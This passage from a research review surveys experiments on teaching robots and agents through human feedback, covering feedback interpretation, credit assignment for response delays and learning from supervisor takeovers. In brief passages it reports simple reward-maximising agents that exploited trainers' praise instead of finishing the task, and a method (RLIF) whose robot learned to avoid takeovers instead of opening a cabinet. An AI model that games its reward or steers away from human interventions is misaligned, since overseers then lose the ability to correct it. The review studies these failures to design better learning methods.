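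The kind of reward made no detectable difference to how many people gave feedback containing loops. In a second version of the experiment, 40 people could give only physical rewards and punishments, from biscuits to shocks, and 40 others could give only praise and scolding. Loops appeared in the feedback of 36 people in the first group and 35 in the second.

These experiments did not show whether people would change their feedback when they saw a learner exploit it. Ho and colleagues therefore ran three more experiments, with 180 people each, in which the learners responded to feedback. Each person trained one of six programs for ten rounds. Two treated feedback as evidence about what behaviour the teacher wanted, much as policy shaping does, and the other four treated it as reward to maximise.

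In all three experiments, people easily taught the programs that interpreted feedback as evidence how to reach the house. The programs that maximised reward learned to stay on the path, but many kept collecting praise there instead of entering the house. They could learn the task, since simulated teachers eventually taught it to all six programs by giving a large reward for arriving and punishing steps backwards or into the garden.

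The human teachers didn't switch to such a strategy. In the first of the three experiments, they didn't reduce their praise for intermediate steps any more for programs that exploited it than for the others. They even gave slightly more of this praise to programs that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

In the third experiment, the learners appeared on screen as preschool children instead of dogs, and people again taught the interpreting programs more successfully. This experiment comes closest to testing a parent-like trainer, although the participants were online workers who clicked on a drawing.

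Ho and colleagues' results are strong evidence against treating feedback as ordinary reward. They support the policy shaping view that feedback is evidence about the right behaviour, but not every assumption of policy shaping. In the first experiment, 15 people rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones, as that view predicts. Another 16 rewarded any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, so a program that assumed each "good" marked the best action would have misinterpreted their feedback.

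Other results fit COACH. When 41 people trained a dog programmed to improve, their praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.05 a day on the scale from −1 to 1. After seven days without a mistake, it still averaged 0.43, whereas the advantage of a fully learned action is zero. In a similar experiment with 37 people, the average correlation between trainers' ratings of the dog's ability and its actual ability was 0.95. COACH depends on trainers being able to judge the learner's current behaviour, which they evidently can in a small task like this. Ho and colleagues didn't test TAMER or COACH as learners, so these experiments can't show which would have learned better from these trainers.

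### Training Nexi by reward alone

In 2013, Knox and colleagues used TAMER to train Nexi, a wheeled social robot, with only live human reward. Their study was a demonstration with a single trainer, not a comparison between groups. They described it as the first time anyone had taught a robot purely through reward that a person gave at will.

The trainer moved an object around the floor, and Nexi's program received the object's distance and direction. At each step, the robot could turn left, turn right, move forward or stay still. The trainer held a presentation remote with one button for a reward of 1 and another for −1. Knox, the first author, taught five behaviours. The learning program was the same for all of them, so only Knox's feedback and handling of the object determined what Nexi learned.

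| Behaviour | What Nexi learned to do | Active training | Whole session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to | Turn to the object, approach it and stop just in front | 27.3 min | 38.5 min |
| Keep conversational distance | Approach the object and stop about 60 cm away | 9.5 min | 11.4 min |
| Look away | Turn until it faces away from the object | 5.9 min | 7.9 min |
| Toy tantrum | Stay still if the object is close in front, otherwise turn from side to side | 4.7 min | 6.9 min |
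| Magnetic control | Move away from an object behind its back, as if repelled | 7.3 min | 16.4 min |

Each action lasted at least 1.5 seconds, so the behaviour that was quickest to teach took fewer than 200 actions. That is very little experience for a learner that starts with no knowledge of the task.

Many earlier sessions had failed, nearly always because Knox and the program had different information about what was happening. One cause was that the robot, Nexi, took a moment to start moving visibly after the program chose a new action, so Knox could still be judging the old action when the program had already begun the next. Knox and colleagues made the actions longer, 2.5 seconds for turns and 1.5 seconds for the others, to give the trainer time to judge the robot's visible movement.

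The most common cause was that the object had moved out of range of the infrared cameras that tracked it, so the program kept using the last position it had recorded. If Knox praised Nexi for turning towards the object, the program linked the praise to the object's old position. Knox and colleagues added an alarm that sounded whenever the cameras lost the object, and the remaining four behaviours then succeeded in consecutive sessions.

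Those four took much less time than the first, partly because of the alarm and partly because Knox had gained half a day of practice and found a better teaching strategy.

In both kinds of failure, the trainer's feedback matched what the trainer saw but not what the program had recorded. This makes the feedback less consistent for the learner, just as a careless trainer would. The artificial trainers in earlier experiments didn't have this problem, because they received the same description of the situation as the learner. The study shows that a person can teach a physical robot by reward alone, but the only trainer was Knox, who had helped to invent TAMER.

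### Advice, ratings and a robot that disagrees

Other experiments let trainers send more than one kind of message, such as a suggestion for the next action and a judgement of the last one.

In *Multi-Channel Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Tasks*, Koert, Kircher and colleagues (2020) had 20 people teach a robot arm through a touch screen. Eleven had never interacted with a robot. The arm showed each planned action before carrying it out, and people could always reject it. One version of the screen also let them suggest a different action, while the other let them rate the action as good or bad afterwards. Everyone used both versions, in random order.

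In the first task, the arm had to finish a cocktail by adding lemon juice and sugar to a bowl. Without a person, it needed a median of 111 attempts to reach 80 percent of the maximum reward. It needed 5 with suggestions and 5.5 with ratings. These figures exclude one person whose robot never reached that level with suggestions and two whose robots never reached it with ratings.

The small difference between suggestions and ratings wasn't significant, but this doesn't mean that ratings are as informative as advice, because people who couldn't suggest an action often used ratings to give advice slowly. They rejected one proposal after another until the robot offered the one they wanted, then praised it. Ten attempts took a median of 28 minutes this way, compared with 17 minutes with suggestions, and 18 of the 20 people said they could communicate better with suggestions.

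Ratings also caused more misunderstandings. One participant gave the robot a bad rating for first proposing the wrong action, even when it then carried out the right one, and that robot learned poorly. Others rated how well the arm had gripped an object, but the program treated the ratings as feedback on the choice of action.

In the second task, Koert and colleagues deliberately gave people too little information. The arm had to sort objects into two boxes by weight, which it could sense but the person couldn't see. The objects were orange or blue, and colour was unrelated to weight, so people could easily form the wrong theory about how to sort them.

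The robot had a setting called self-confidence, β, between 0 and 1, to help it cope with wrong advice. When choosing what to propose, it used its own Q-values with probability β and otherwise used a record of the person's past advice and ratings. If the person suggested an action that the Q-values didn't favour, the robot questioned it, also with probability β, by showing a message on the screen with an alternative. The person then made the final decision.

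The value of β stayed at zero for about seven attempts, then rose by 0.2 per attempt until it reached 1. Koert and colleagues chose this schedule to suit the task and acknowledge that it didn't measure how much the robot had learned. A robot on a fixed schedule can therefore become confident in a bad policy.

Robots trained by people reached the maximum reward after a median of 12 attempts with suggestions and 11 with ratings, compared with 16.5 without a person. People could still help with the general structure of the task, such as going to the object before trying to pick it up. Koert and colleagues didn't test live users with a robot that lacked self-confidence, so only their simulations show what self-confidence contributed. In those simulations, a trainer who picked boxes at random harmed learning, and the rising β removed the harm.

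People's reactions to being questioned varied. Eight of the 20 accepted everything the robot proposed, while six refused more than 60 percent and one refused them all. One participant wrote, "Me and the robot are a real team now." Another wrote, "I feel, you want to force your opinion on me." Several wanted the robot to explain its reasons or tell them whether it could see colours or feel weights. Without such explanations, a robot that has learned the right policy can still sort objects wrongly because its trainer keeps overruling it.

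### Six additional kinds of input

Beierling, Beierling and Vollmer (2025), in *The power of combined modalities in interactive robot learning*, gave people more options at once. They had 33 people who were new to the robot teach an arm to play minigolf. After every two swings, each participant marked one, both or neither as good. This was the only feedback available to the 15 people in the baseline group. The other 18 also had six additional inputs:

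| Input | What the person communicates | What the program does |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Make later swings more like this one | Increases the swing's reward from 100 to 150 and reduces the influence of older swings |
| Correction | Avoid swings like this one | Changes the swing's reward from −100 to −150 |
| Demonstration | Swing like this (the person moves the arm by hand) | Discards earlier feedback and starts from the demonstrated swing |
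| Exploration | Vary the swings more, or less | Changes how widely new swings differ |
| Speed | Swing faster, or slower | Speeds up or slows down all swings |
| Fallback | Go back to the swing I saved | Discards later progress and starts again from the saved swing |

A trainer could express most of these messages by voice, gesture or button. Adding gestures to speech helps a robot recognise which message the trainer is sending. Adding an input for speed lets the trainer send a message that a choice between two swings can't express.

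Each robot made 80 swings. The robots hit the ball straight into the hole a median of 5 times in the baseline group and 26.5 times in the group with all the inputs. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person with all the inputs has roughly an 84 percent chance of having the more successful robot. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 95 percent. Robots in the group with all the inputs also tended to score their first hit sooner, after 18 swings on average instead of 35, but this difference wasn't significant (p = 0.08).

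Seven kinds of input worked better than one in the experiment, but no group had just one of the additional inputs, so the result doesn't show that the combination mattered. The speed setting alone might explain much of the gain. The program applied it after generating a swing, so the baseline group had no direct way to tell a robot with good aim to hit the ball harder.

People ranked guidance among the best inputs, but its use had no measurable relationship with hits. Hits were somewhat more common at higher speeds (a correlation of 0.24) and with less exploration (−0.21). These correlations are hard to interpret, since people may have reduced exploration because their robot had just scored.

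People evidently don't always use the inputs available to them, or use them well. Only two participants completed a demonstration, although the researchers knew that a strategy with demonstrations could teach the task in fewer than 20 swings. Beierling and colleagues suggest that moving the arm by hand seemed like too much effort or that the robot was intimidating. Almost nine in ten participants saved a swing, but only half loaded a saved one at least once.

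The design of a single input can matter too. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a user study in which experts compared simulated robots either two at a time or in groups. The error rate in their preferences was 12.8 percent with pairs and 10.8 percent with groups. After the same amount of time, the group interface produced the better policy in seven out of ten sessions. If the two interfaces were equally good, a result at least this favourable to the group interface would occur by chance about 17 percent of the time.

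### Training the trainer

The experiments so far were designed to fit the learning program to the way people teach. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2025), in *Training People to Reward Robots*, instead taught people to give the feedback that a standard algorithm needs. Twenty novices taught a small robot arm to reach a point. Each person saw an arm position and a proposed movement on a screen, and assigned a reward with a slider. The program learned from just eight of these rewards.

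The correct reward was fixed by a formula:

reward = −0.01 × (distance from target² + size of movement²)

A 20 mm movement starting 30 mm from the target gets a reward of −0.01 × (30² + 20²) = −13, whether it goes towards the target or away from it. Most people would surely want to reward the movement towards the target. The algorithm can learn to prefer that movement without the extra reward, because it also counts the higher rewards available closer to the target.

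All twenty participants practised on the same series of examples, which changed one thing at a time, first the direction of the movement, then the distance from the target, then the size of the movement. Ten received guidance from a second bar on the screen, which showed the ideal reward next to their own. The other ten did not see the ideal reward.

In the guided group, the error in the rewards fell by 83 percent, and the error in the path of the robots they taught fell by 89 percent (p = 0.013). The group that practiced without guidance didn't improve significantly.

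Sun and colleagues then tested whether the skill carried over to a second task, moving the arm to a line instead of a point. The guided group's rewards were 64 percent more accurate than before training. The abstract also presents a 70 percent drop in the robots' path error as an effect of the training, but that drop wasn't significant (p = 0.27). This shows that people learned to give better rewards for a new task, but not that their robots performed better. Even the evidence for better rewards is weaker than it looks, because the p-values for reward error are far too small to come from ten people, so the tests probably counted each person's eight rewards separately.

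Ten more people taught the arm by showing it the right movements directly. For short movements, their robots followed the ideal path more closely than robots trained with rewards. In the first task, the robots trained with rewards did better when the movement lasted longer than about 2.8 seconds.

The guided participants were learning to treat feedback as reward, which Ho and colleagues' participants hadn't done without training. This training works for simple tasks, but someone has to know the ideal rewards for at least one practice task, and people have to suppress their natural judgements. Sun and colleagues tested their participants straight after the training, on still images, so it isn't known whether the habit would last or carry over to a moving robot.

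*Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (2026) describes a plan for a longer test in which care providers teach a pair of robot arms by demonstration over several visits. One group has an extra first visit to practise teaching. The planned comparison includes how well people can predict the robot's performance, how much they trust it and how hard they find the work.

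### People compared with simulated trainers

Experiments with live trainers confirmed that correct advice greatly speeds up early learning, the main benefit found with simulated trainers. In Koert and colleagues' cocktail task, a simulated trainer who suggested the right action at every step made learning up to 10 times faster, and live users made it about 20 times faster. These figures may not be directly comparable, but untrained people were clearly good advisers in a task they understood.

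Unlike the artificial trainers, people also noticed their own ignorance. In the sorting task, they gave less advice about which box to use in their second session (median 21 pieces) than in their first (median 29), though the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.052). Some people, however, kept giving advice after realising that they didn't understand the rule. A simulated trainer with a fixed probability of error can't represent either response.

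People cooperated less than the simulations assumed. Koert and colleagues' simulated person accepted the robot's objections every time, whereas most of the live users rejected at least some. Ho and colleagues' simulated teachers could follow a reward scheme that most people didn't adopt.

In a virtual-reality experiment for *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), four of the 48 people who completed the session gave no feedback, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. When Koert and colleagues calculated learning speed, they left out sessions in which the robot hadn't learned enough. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing two interfaces, but they make the average trainer look better than a robot's owner might be.

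The experiments also involve a trade-off between sample size and realism. Ho and colleagues studied hundreds of people, but only with drawings on a small grid. The experiments with real robots had at most 20 people per condition, which is enough to detect a large effect but not to show that two methods are equally good or to describe the rare trainers for whom a method fails. Most people taught for less than an hour with each method, on a single occasion, so these experiments can't show how feedback changes when the novelty wears off, or when people are tired or come back after a week.

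These experiments also provide little evidence about voice and gesture, because almost all the feedback came through sliders, buttons and touch screens. Some of Koert and colleagues' participants asked to speak to the robot instead. The untrained participants usually didn't have to react quickly, either. The virtual dogs waited for a response after every step, Koert and colleagues' robot waited up to ten seconds, and the minigolf robot waited for a button press. Only Nexi and the TurtleBot kept moving while their trainers decided what to do, and each was trained by an author of its study.

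## Measurements of when people respond

The TurtleBot in the COACH experiment chose a movement about 30 times a second, so a trainer who took half a second to press a button responded about 15 actions late. If the program applies the trainer's "good" to the latest action, it may reward an action the trainer hadn't yet seen.

People can also give feedback before an action, as Sophie's players did when they sent rewards for an action they wanted next. Deciding which actions a piece of feedback refers to is called credit assignment.

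Trainers can easily judge each action when the learner acts slowly. In the first tests of TAMER, the method that predicts a trainer's judgement of each action, Knox and Stone had people train an agent to play Tetris. The agent took less than one action per second, so people could judge each one. In the Mountain Car task, an action lasted about 150 milliseconds, which is too short for anyone to judge it before the next one begins.

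### Spreading a signal over recent actions

Knox and Stone's remedy was to divide each signal among several recent steps. They started from a curve, f(x), that describes how likely each delay x is. If the feedback arrives now, a step that began b seconds ago and ended a seconds ago receives this share of it:

credit = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = a to x = b

This is the probability that the trainer was reacting to that step. The shares add up to 1.

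Suppose that all delays between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds are equally likely, as Knox and colleagues assumed when they trained the robot Nexi. Each step lasts 0.3 seconds, and the trainer says "good" just as a step ends.

| Step | Time before the feedback | Overlap with the range of delays | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest | 0 to 0.3 s | 0.1 s | 1/6 |
| One earlier | 0.3 to 0.6 s | 0.3 s | 1/2 |
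| Two earlier | 0.6 to 0.9 s | 0.2 s | 1/3 |

TAMER weights its predictions for the three steps by these shares, adds them up and compares the total with the feedback. It then corrects each prediction in proportion to its share. If all three predictions start at zero, "good" counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.3, the predictions rise by 0.05, 0.15 and 0.10.

If the trainer meant the middle step, half of the credit has gone to the wrong actions. These errors partly cancel out if the neighbouring actions vary, because a bad action that gets some of a neighbour's praise will also receive criticism of its own. But an action that always comes just before a good one will keep getting some of the good one's praise.

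Longer actions make it easier to match a signal to the right action. Nexi's actions lasted at least 1.5 seconds, so a signal that arrived more than 0.8 seconds into an action belonged entirely to that action. If signals arrive at random moments, the program has to split about 40 percent of them between two actions when each action lasts 1.5 seconds, and 24 percent when each lasts 2.5 seconds. With steps of 0.3 seconds, it has to split every signal.

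For Mountain Car, Knox and Stone used delays of 0.2 to 0.6 seconds. They excluded shorter delays because studies of response times suggested that people can't react in less than 0.2 seconds. With steps of 0.15 seconds, a signal that arrives at the end of a step gives that step no credit, and the three steps before it receive 1/4, 3/8 and 3/8, counting back from the most recent.

Nineteen people trained Mountain Car agents this way. On average, their agents did better over the first five episodes than a SARSA agent tuned for 20 episodes, and about as well after that. Knox and Stone didn't test a version that gave all the credit to the latest action, so the experiment doesn't show how much spreading the credit helped.

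The method assumes that each signal refers to a single step, which Knox and Stone expected to be wrong sometimes. It also assumes that the delay curve is right, though they chose it in advance instead of measuring it for each trainer.

### Wider windows and fixed shifts

In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) used a neural network to extend TAMER to learn from images. They assumed that all feedback delays between 0.2 and 4 seconds were equally likely. They tested the method on the Atari game Bowling at about 20 steps per second, so each feedback signal applied equally to 76 steps.

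Deep TAMER doesn't compare the feedback with one combined prediction. It moves the prediction for each of the 76 steps towards the trainer's judgement, with a weight given by the delay curve:

loss = credit × [Ĥ(s, a) − h]²

Here Ĥ(s, a) is the predicted judgement and h is the actual one. The program also stores every signal with its steps and reuses them in an extra update every ten steps. People gave feedback about once every 25 steps, so a typical step fell within the range of about three signals. This overlap helps average out a mistimed signal, but it also blurs the difference between neighbouring actions.

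Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes after a practice session. All the agents played at least as well as their trainers, and six played better. With the original TAMER, five other trainers failed to produce a useful agent, probably because its simpler model couldn't handle images. The result shows that the neural network helped, but not whether the wide window did, because Warnell and colleagues didn't vary the window.

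In *GUIDE*, Zhang, Ji and colleagues (2024) changed how people gave feedback by having trainers move a mouse pointer over a scale throughout the session, so the program had a rating for every step. The ratings range from −1 to 1, according to *Pref-GUIDE* (2025), which describes a successor to the method. GUIDE adds the ratings to the task's own reward and also trains a model to imitate them. This model takes over the rating when the person stops.

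GUIDE collects continuous ratings and shifts the whole stream back by a fixed time, so it needs no window. The shift is 2 seconds for Bowling and 1 second for two maze games, Find Treasure and Hide-and-Seek. Zhang and colleagues chose these delays by trying the tasks themselves.

Fifty people trained agents with GUIDE, giving ten minutes of feedback for each game. In the two maze games, these agents' success rates were up to 40 percentage points higher than those of agents trained with an adapted version of Deep TAMER. But GUIDE also used the task's reward, which the adapted Deep TAMER did not, so the result doesn't show that GUIDE's fixed shift handles delay better than Deep TAMER's window.

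Zhang and colleagues used the same shift for everyone in a given game, although they acknowledge that delay varies between tasks and people. People with faster reflexes tended to train better agents in Hide-and-Seek, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that their quicker feedback matched the right actions more closely. This would be expected if a single shift suited some trainers better than others.

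Neither method can handle feedback for an action that hasn't happened yet. Deep TAMER gives such an action a weight of zero.

### Why one delay doesn't fit every reaction

Stiber, Taylor and Huang (2022), in *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection*, measured how quickly people's faces change when a robot makes a mistake. The 23 participants believed they were teaching a robot arm to unpack boxes of pasta, but the arm's movements were programmed in advance. It dropped the second box. Two observers went through the videos frame by frame.

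The first visible change in a participant's face came an average of 0.5 seconds after the error, with a standard deviation of 0.68 seconds. If the delays followed a bell curve, only about a third of them would lie between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds, the range Knox and colleagues assumed for Nexi. Nearly a quarter would be negative, meaning the person reacted before the error began.

Delays can be negative because some errors develop slowly and the observers marked the start of an error only when they were certain of it. In a later sorting task, one participant reacted before that point. Two of the original 23 participants showed no visible reaction, and two others reacted whenever the robot picked something up.

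The reactions lasted nearly 12 seconds on average, so a program that treated every video frame showing a frown as new criticism would punish many actions that came after the mistake.

Programs also take time to recognise a reaction. Stiber and colleagues built a program that looked for signs of an error in the latest 3.67 seconds of facial movements. It typically reported the dropped box about three seconds after it fell, although people's faces had changed after half a second. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) therefore measures detection delay up to when the program recognises a spoken or facial reaction, not when the person starts to react. A delay curve based only on human reaction times would underestimate the delay in such a system.

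People may also act early because they expect a mistake. Bıyık, in *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, describes a method called MILE that models when a person will take control from a robot, which researchers call an intervention. The person compares the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot:

probability of takeover = Φ(value of own action − value of expected robot action − effort)

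Φ converts the result into a probability, with 0 giving 50 percent. Suppose the effort of taking over lowers the result by 0.5. The probability that the person takes over is then 69 percent if they think their own action is worth 1 more than the robot's, and 31 percent if they think the two actions are equally good.

Because the comparison is based on what the person expects, they can take over before any error, or when the robot was about to act correctly. If the person could have stepped in and didn't, the model infers that they probably found the robot's behaviour acceptable, whereas TAMER learns nothing from silence.

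### Takeovers that follow stalled progress

Sometimes there is no single mistake to measure a delay from. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot as it learned three tasks. The researchers then used a well-trained program to estimate how good each of the robot's actions was and how promising each situation was.

The robot's actions just before a takeover were about as good as its actions at other times, so a single bad action didn't explain why people stepped in. What distinguished the takeovers was that the situation had stopped improving, or had become worse, over a stretch of time. Teegavarapu and colleagues turned this into a simple rule:

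progress = value of the situation now − value of the situation k steps ago

The simulated person takes over with one probability if progress falls below a threshold and with another if it doesn't. To check this rule, the researchers ranked six learning methods by how well they did with the simulated person and with real people. The two rankings were identical. Rankings based on the quality of single actions, or on random takeovers, agreed less well with the ranking from real people. The researchers compared only six methods and had chosen the rule's settings to fit human data, but the result supports their view of when people step in.

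Gradual loss of patience is a problem for any method that attributes a takeover to the action a fixed time before it. If a robot fumbles with a cup for five seconds, the supervisor loses patience over the whole period, and the last fumble may be no worse than the first.

*Res-HIL* (2026) spreads a penalty over several steps before a takeover, much as TAMER spreads credit. The last step gets the full penalty, and each earlier step gets a fixed fraction of the next one's penalty. With a fraction of one half, the last three steps, counting back from the takeover, would get penalties of 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The program applies penalties only for the first few takeovers in each episode, to keep them from outweighing the reward for success.

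The largest penalty therefore falls on the robot's last action before it lost control. In the example with 0.3-second steps, TAMER gives that action the smallest share because a person has hardly had time to react to it. If the supervisor was late, the last action may have been an attempt to recover.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method, Q-OIL, learns from the person's correction rather than from what came before it. It gives the robot a bonus for the actions the person takes during a takeover. An ordinary learner would pass part of this bonus back to the actions that led to the takeover, and so learn to get into situations that need one. Q-OIL prevents this by keeping two sets of value estimates. One includes the bonus, and the other, which passes rewards back to earlier steps, includes only the task's own reward.

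### The same failure, watched five times

The variation between takeovers could come from differences between situations, or from people being inconsistent in the same situation. To separate the two in *GAINS*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one behind GUIDE, collected 100 videos of a robot failing at 52 tasks. Two operators watched each video five times, marking when they would have stepped in.

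More than half of the intervention times differed by over 10 frames, or a third of a second at 30 frames per second. One operator was much less consistent than the other. Of that operator's times, 39 percent differed by 20 to 50 frames and 13 percent by more than 100 frames, or over 3.3 seconds.

No fixed shift can correct this, because the person and the robot's behaviour were the same each time. A window wide enough to cover a 3.3-second difference would also include many harmless actions. However, some of the variation may come from the repetition, since someone who has already seen the robot drop a spoon may step in sooner the next time.

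### Choosing actions by their worse outcomes

GAINS learns how much the results of an action vary, then chooses actions whose results are reasonably good even in bad cases. It doesn't estimate how late a takeover was. The robot receives a reward of 10 for completing the task and −1 for the step just before a takeover or for breaking a safety rule.

An ordinary Q-value is an average, which can hide large differences. Suppose one way of grasping a cup always leads to a total reward of 6, while another leads to 9.5 in 70 percent of attempts and −1 in the other 30 percent, when the supervisor steps in and the attempt goes wrong. An ordinary learner would prefer the second grasp because its average is higher, at 6.35.

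GAINS instead estimates a range of possible totals for each action. To act, it draws several candidate actions from its policy and compares only the lower part of each range. In the worse half of attempts, the risky grasp averages 3.2 and the steady one still earns 6, so the robot chooses the steady one.

Zhang and colleagues used the lowest 50 or 70 percent of outcomes, depending on the task. When they used only the lowest 10 percent, a robot learning to pick up a cube became so cautious that it learned more slowly. When they used the lowest 90 percent, it gave too little weight to takeovers and safety violations.

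Zhang and colleagues compared GAINS with several methods, including RLIF, which, like GAINS, treats a takeover as a sign of failure but learns only an average value for each action. The original RLIF receives no reward for finishing the task. In a cabinet-opening test, it did well at first and then got worse, because it was learning to avoid takeovers rather than to open the cabinet. For a fairer comparison, they gave RLIF the same success rewards and safety penalties as GAINS.

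In four simulated tasks, people decided when to take over, and a trained program then made the correction. Overall, GAINS's success rate was 22 percent higher than RLIF's. The advantage was largest in a box-arranging task, where GAINS succeeded 94 percent of the time. On two easier tasks, a method that mostly imitated the corrections did as well as GAINS.

Two details make it hard to credit these gains to better handling of inconsistent timing. Zhang and colleagues used GAINS to train the programs that made the corrections in the two hardest tasks, so the corrections may have suited GAINS better than the other methods. They also tested GAINS in the box task with one part removed at a time. The success rate fell by 13.4 percent when the robot took actions straight from its policy without first comparing their worse outcomes, but it fell by 30.7 percent when they undid a change to how the program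 handles large prediction errors. That change is meant to help the robot learn from rare successes and has little to do with when people step in.

GAINS also worked on two real robot arms, one picking up a spoon and the other plugging in a USB connector. Both succeeded more than 90 percent of the time after 35 to 60 minutes of training. RLIF did poorly with the connector. Zhang and colleagues think this was because the person couldn't see the plug clearly and so stepped in late or at the wrong moment, but they didn't measure the delays. An experiment that deliberately varied how consistent the takeovers were would test their explanation directly.

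### Asking supervisors how late they were

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives a reason why late takeovers teach less. If a supervisor takes the wheel when a car is about to hit a tree, the car learns to avoid a tree at the last moment, but not to stay on the road.

The Learning from Delayed Interventions method describes a distracted supervisor by a tolerance threshold, α. The supervisor takes over when the robot's errors over a recent stretch of time add up to more than α. Suppose a car drifts further from its lane at each step, with errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and so on. A supervisor with a tolerance of 0.5 takes over at the third step, when the total reaches 0.6, and one with a tolerance of 2 takes over at the sixth, when it reaches 2.1. A sudden, serious error can trigger an immediate takeover at either tolerance.

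The program isn't given the size of the errors, so it infers it by comparing stretches of driving. If one stretch triggered a takeover at a tolerance of 2 and another passed without a takeover at a tolerance of 1, the first must have contained more error, because its total was above 2 and the other's was at most 1. If the tolerances were reversed, the comparison would be inconclusive, because a tolerant supervisor may have let worse driving pass.

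From many such pairs, the program learns a cost for each action in each situation. It adds up the costs in each stretch and converts the totals into a probability:

P(first stretch is worse) = exp(cost₁) / (exp(cost₁) + exp(cost₂))

With total costs of 3 and 1, this probability is 88 percent. The program adjusts the costs until the probabilities fit the comparisons, so nobody has to say which action caused a takeover. An action that is just as common in acceptable driving can't explain the difference between the stretches, so the program shifts the cost to actions that appear mainly before takeovers.

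The comparisons alone weren't enough. Zhu and colleagues also altered the expert's actions by random amounts and trained the program to rate larger alterations as worse. Without this step, nearly every car on a simulated highway crashed or left the road. Finally, the car learned to imitate the expert's corrections and to avoid actions rated as bad at other times.

To find the tolerance, the researchers asked supervisors after each takeover to choose one of four levels:

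- 1: the car had made a minor mistake
- 2: it had made a serious mistake that would lead to a crash within ten steps, or had slowed down badly or missed a clear opportunity
- 3: it needed immediate help
- 4: it had already crashed, or the takeover came too late to save it

People supervised simulated cars on three kinds of road. The table compares how often the cars crashed, left the road or drove on the wrong side under the new method, under HG-DAgger, which only imitates corrections, and under EIL, which treats driving within a fixed time before a takeover as bad.

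| Road | HG-DAgger | EIL | Learning from Delayed Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

On the highway, the new method's cars also travelled nearly twice as far as HG-DAgger's. On the roundabout, they completed the task more often, at 72 percent versus 61 percent. At the intersection, they crashed a little less but finished no more often, perhaps because other simulated cars collided and blocked the way.

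The highway experiment had more than 2,200 takeovers, the most of any task, which may partly explain why the method did so well there. The method's performance also depended on the supervisors' reports. Zhu and colleagues had asked the supervisors to aim for a particular tolerance on each drive. When the program used that target instead of their reports, the failure rate rose from 34 to 58 percent, which was still better than the other methods.

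The four levels measure how serious the situation had become, not how many seconds the supervisor took to respond. A careful supervisor who reacts at once to a car swerving in front would still report a 3. The method only needs a measure of how much error the supervisor had allowed to build up, but in this case it would classify an alert person as a tolerant one.

Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of delay by replacing the human supervisor with a program that helped a simulated humanoid to move. With equal amounts of low-, average- and high-delay data, HG-DAgger earned average rewards of 4,165, 3,714 and 3,343. The new method earned 3,863 with the high-delay data, recovering more than half of the reward lost to the delay. Results varied considerably in all of these tests, and the new method was only slightly better than the next-best method.

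The researchers also point out that delay may grow as the robot improves. A supervisor who has seen a car recover from small mistakes will trust it to do so again, and will step in later if it doesn't. A delay measured in the first session could therefore be too short by the tenth. The experiment doesn't measure this effect, because the researchers raised the target tolerance themselves as training went on. But they saw supervisors wait to see whether the car would recover, and some took over too late to prevent a crash.

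### Modelling delay, tolerating it or asking about it

A delay curve like TAMER's is the easiest way to correct for response delays. It requires nothing extra from the trainer and works from the first signal, which matters when a lesson contains fewer than 200 actions, as Nexi's shortest did. It suits quick reactions to separate, visible actions. A designer could also fit the curve to each trainer with a short reaction test, although the GAINS videos suggest that one person's response times would still vary a lot.

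GAINS needs no information about delay, so it can handle a supervisor whose timing changes from moment to moment. However, the robot needs enough experience to learn how much outcomes vary. It may learn that a situation is risky without learning which earlier action made it risky, and it may avoid a good action because a nervous supervisor sometimes interrupts that action.

Asking people provides information that timing can't. Two takeovers may look identical in the record even though one supervisor was alert and the other was checking a phone. But each report takes effort and relies on people knowing how far they let a mistake go before stepping in. Zhu and colleagues argue that people usually do know in hindsight, and that the questions can wait until the end of a session. However, people can't report missing a mistake they didn't notice.

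Researchers can also tell people when to step in. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) reports that the timing of takeovers strongly affected how well real robots learned. In its procedure, the operator completes the task for the robot in the first three to five episodes. After that, the robot explores alone within safety limits, even when it goes badly off course, and the operator demonstrates the task again only after five consecutive failures. Stepping in as early as possible isn't always best, since a robot that never gets into difficulty can't learn to get out of it. The same operator supervised all the training, and the researchers admit that nobody could follow the procedure strictly.

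No experiment has compared these remedies with the same people on the same task. GAINS and Learning from Delayed Interventions both did better than methods that ignore variation in timing, but they were tested on different tasks and against different baselines. A robot could also combine the remedies by starting with a delay curve, learning how much outcomes vary, and asking the supervisor only about takeovers that don't fit the pattern.

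### Takeovers compared with praise, speech and gesture

The GAINS operators watched videos that they knew ended in failure, had no controls, and could do no damage by waiting. A person supervising a real robot might step in sooner to protect the equipment, or later because they were looking elsewhere. The percentages also come from only two operators, too few to show how much people in general vary. Teegavarapu and colleagues recorded live takeovers, but from eight people and with a simulated robot.

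People may time takeovers differently from praise. Taking control takes effort and interrupts the robot, so people have a reason to wait and see whether it recovers. Saying "no" takes almost no effort, so it may come sooner. Praise may come later, because a trainer may want to see an action succeed before approving of it.

Speech and gestures add further delays. A program can't recognise "go left" until the speaker has said most of it, and the gesture recogniser in the table-wiping experiments based each decision on 0.7 seconds of movement. If a trainer says "no" and shakes a hand at the same moment, the program may receive the word and the gesture at different times and apply them to different actions. To combine them correctly, it would need a separate delay curve for each channel, and none of these experiments measured one for spoken praise or gestures.
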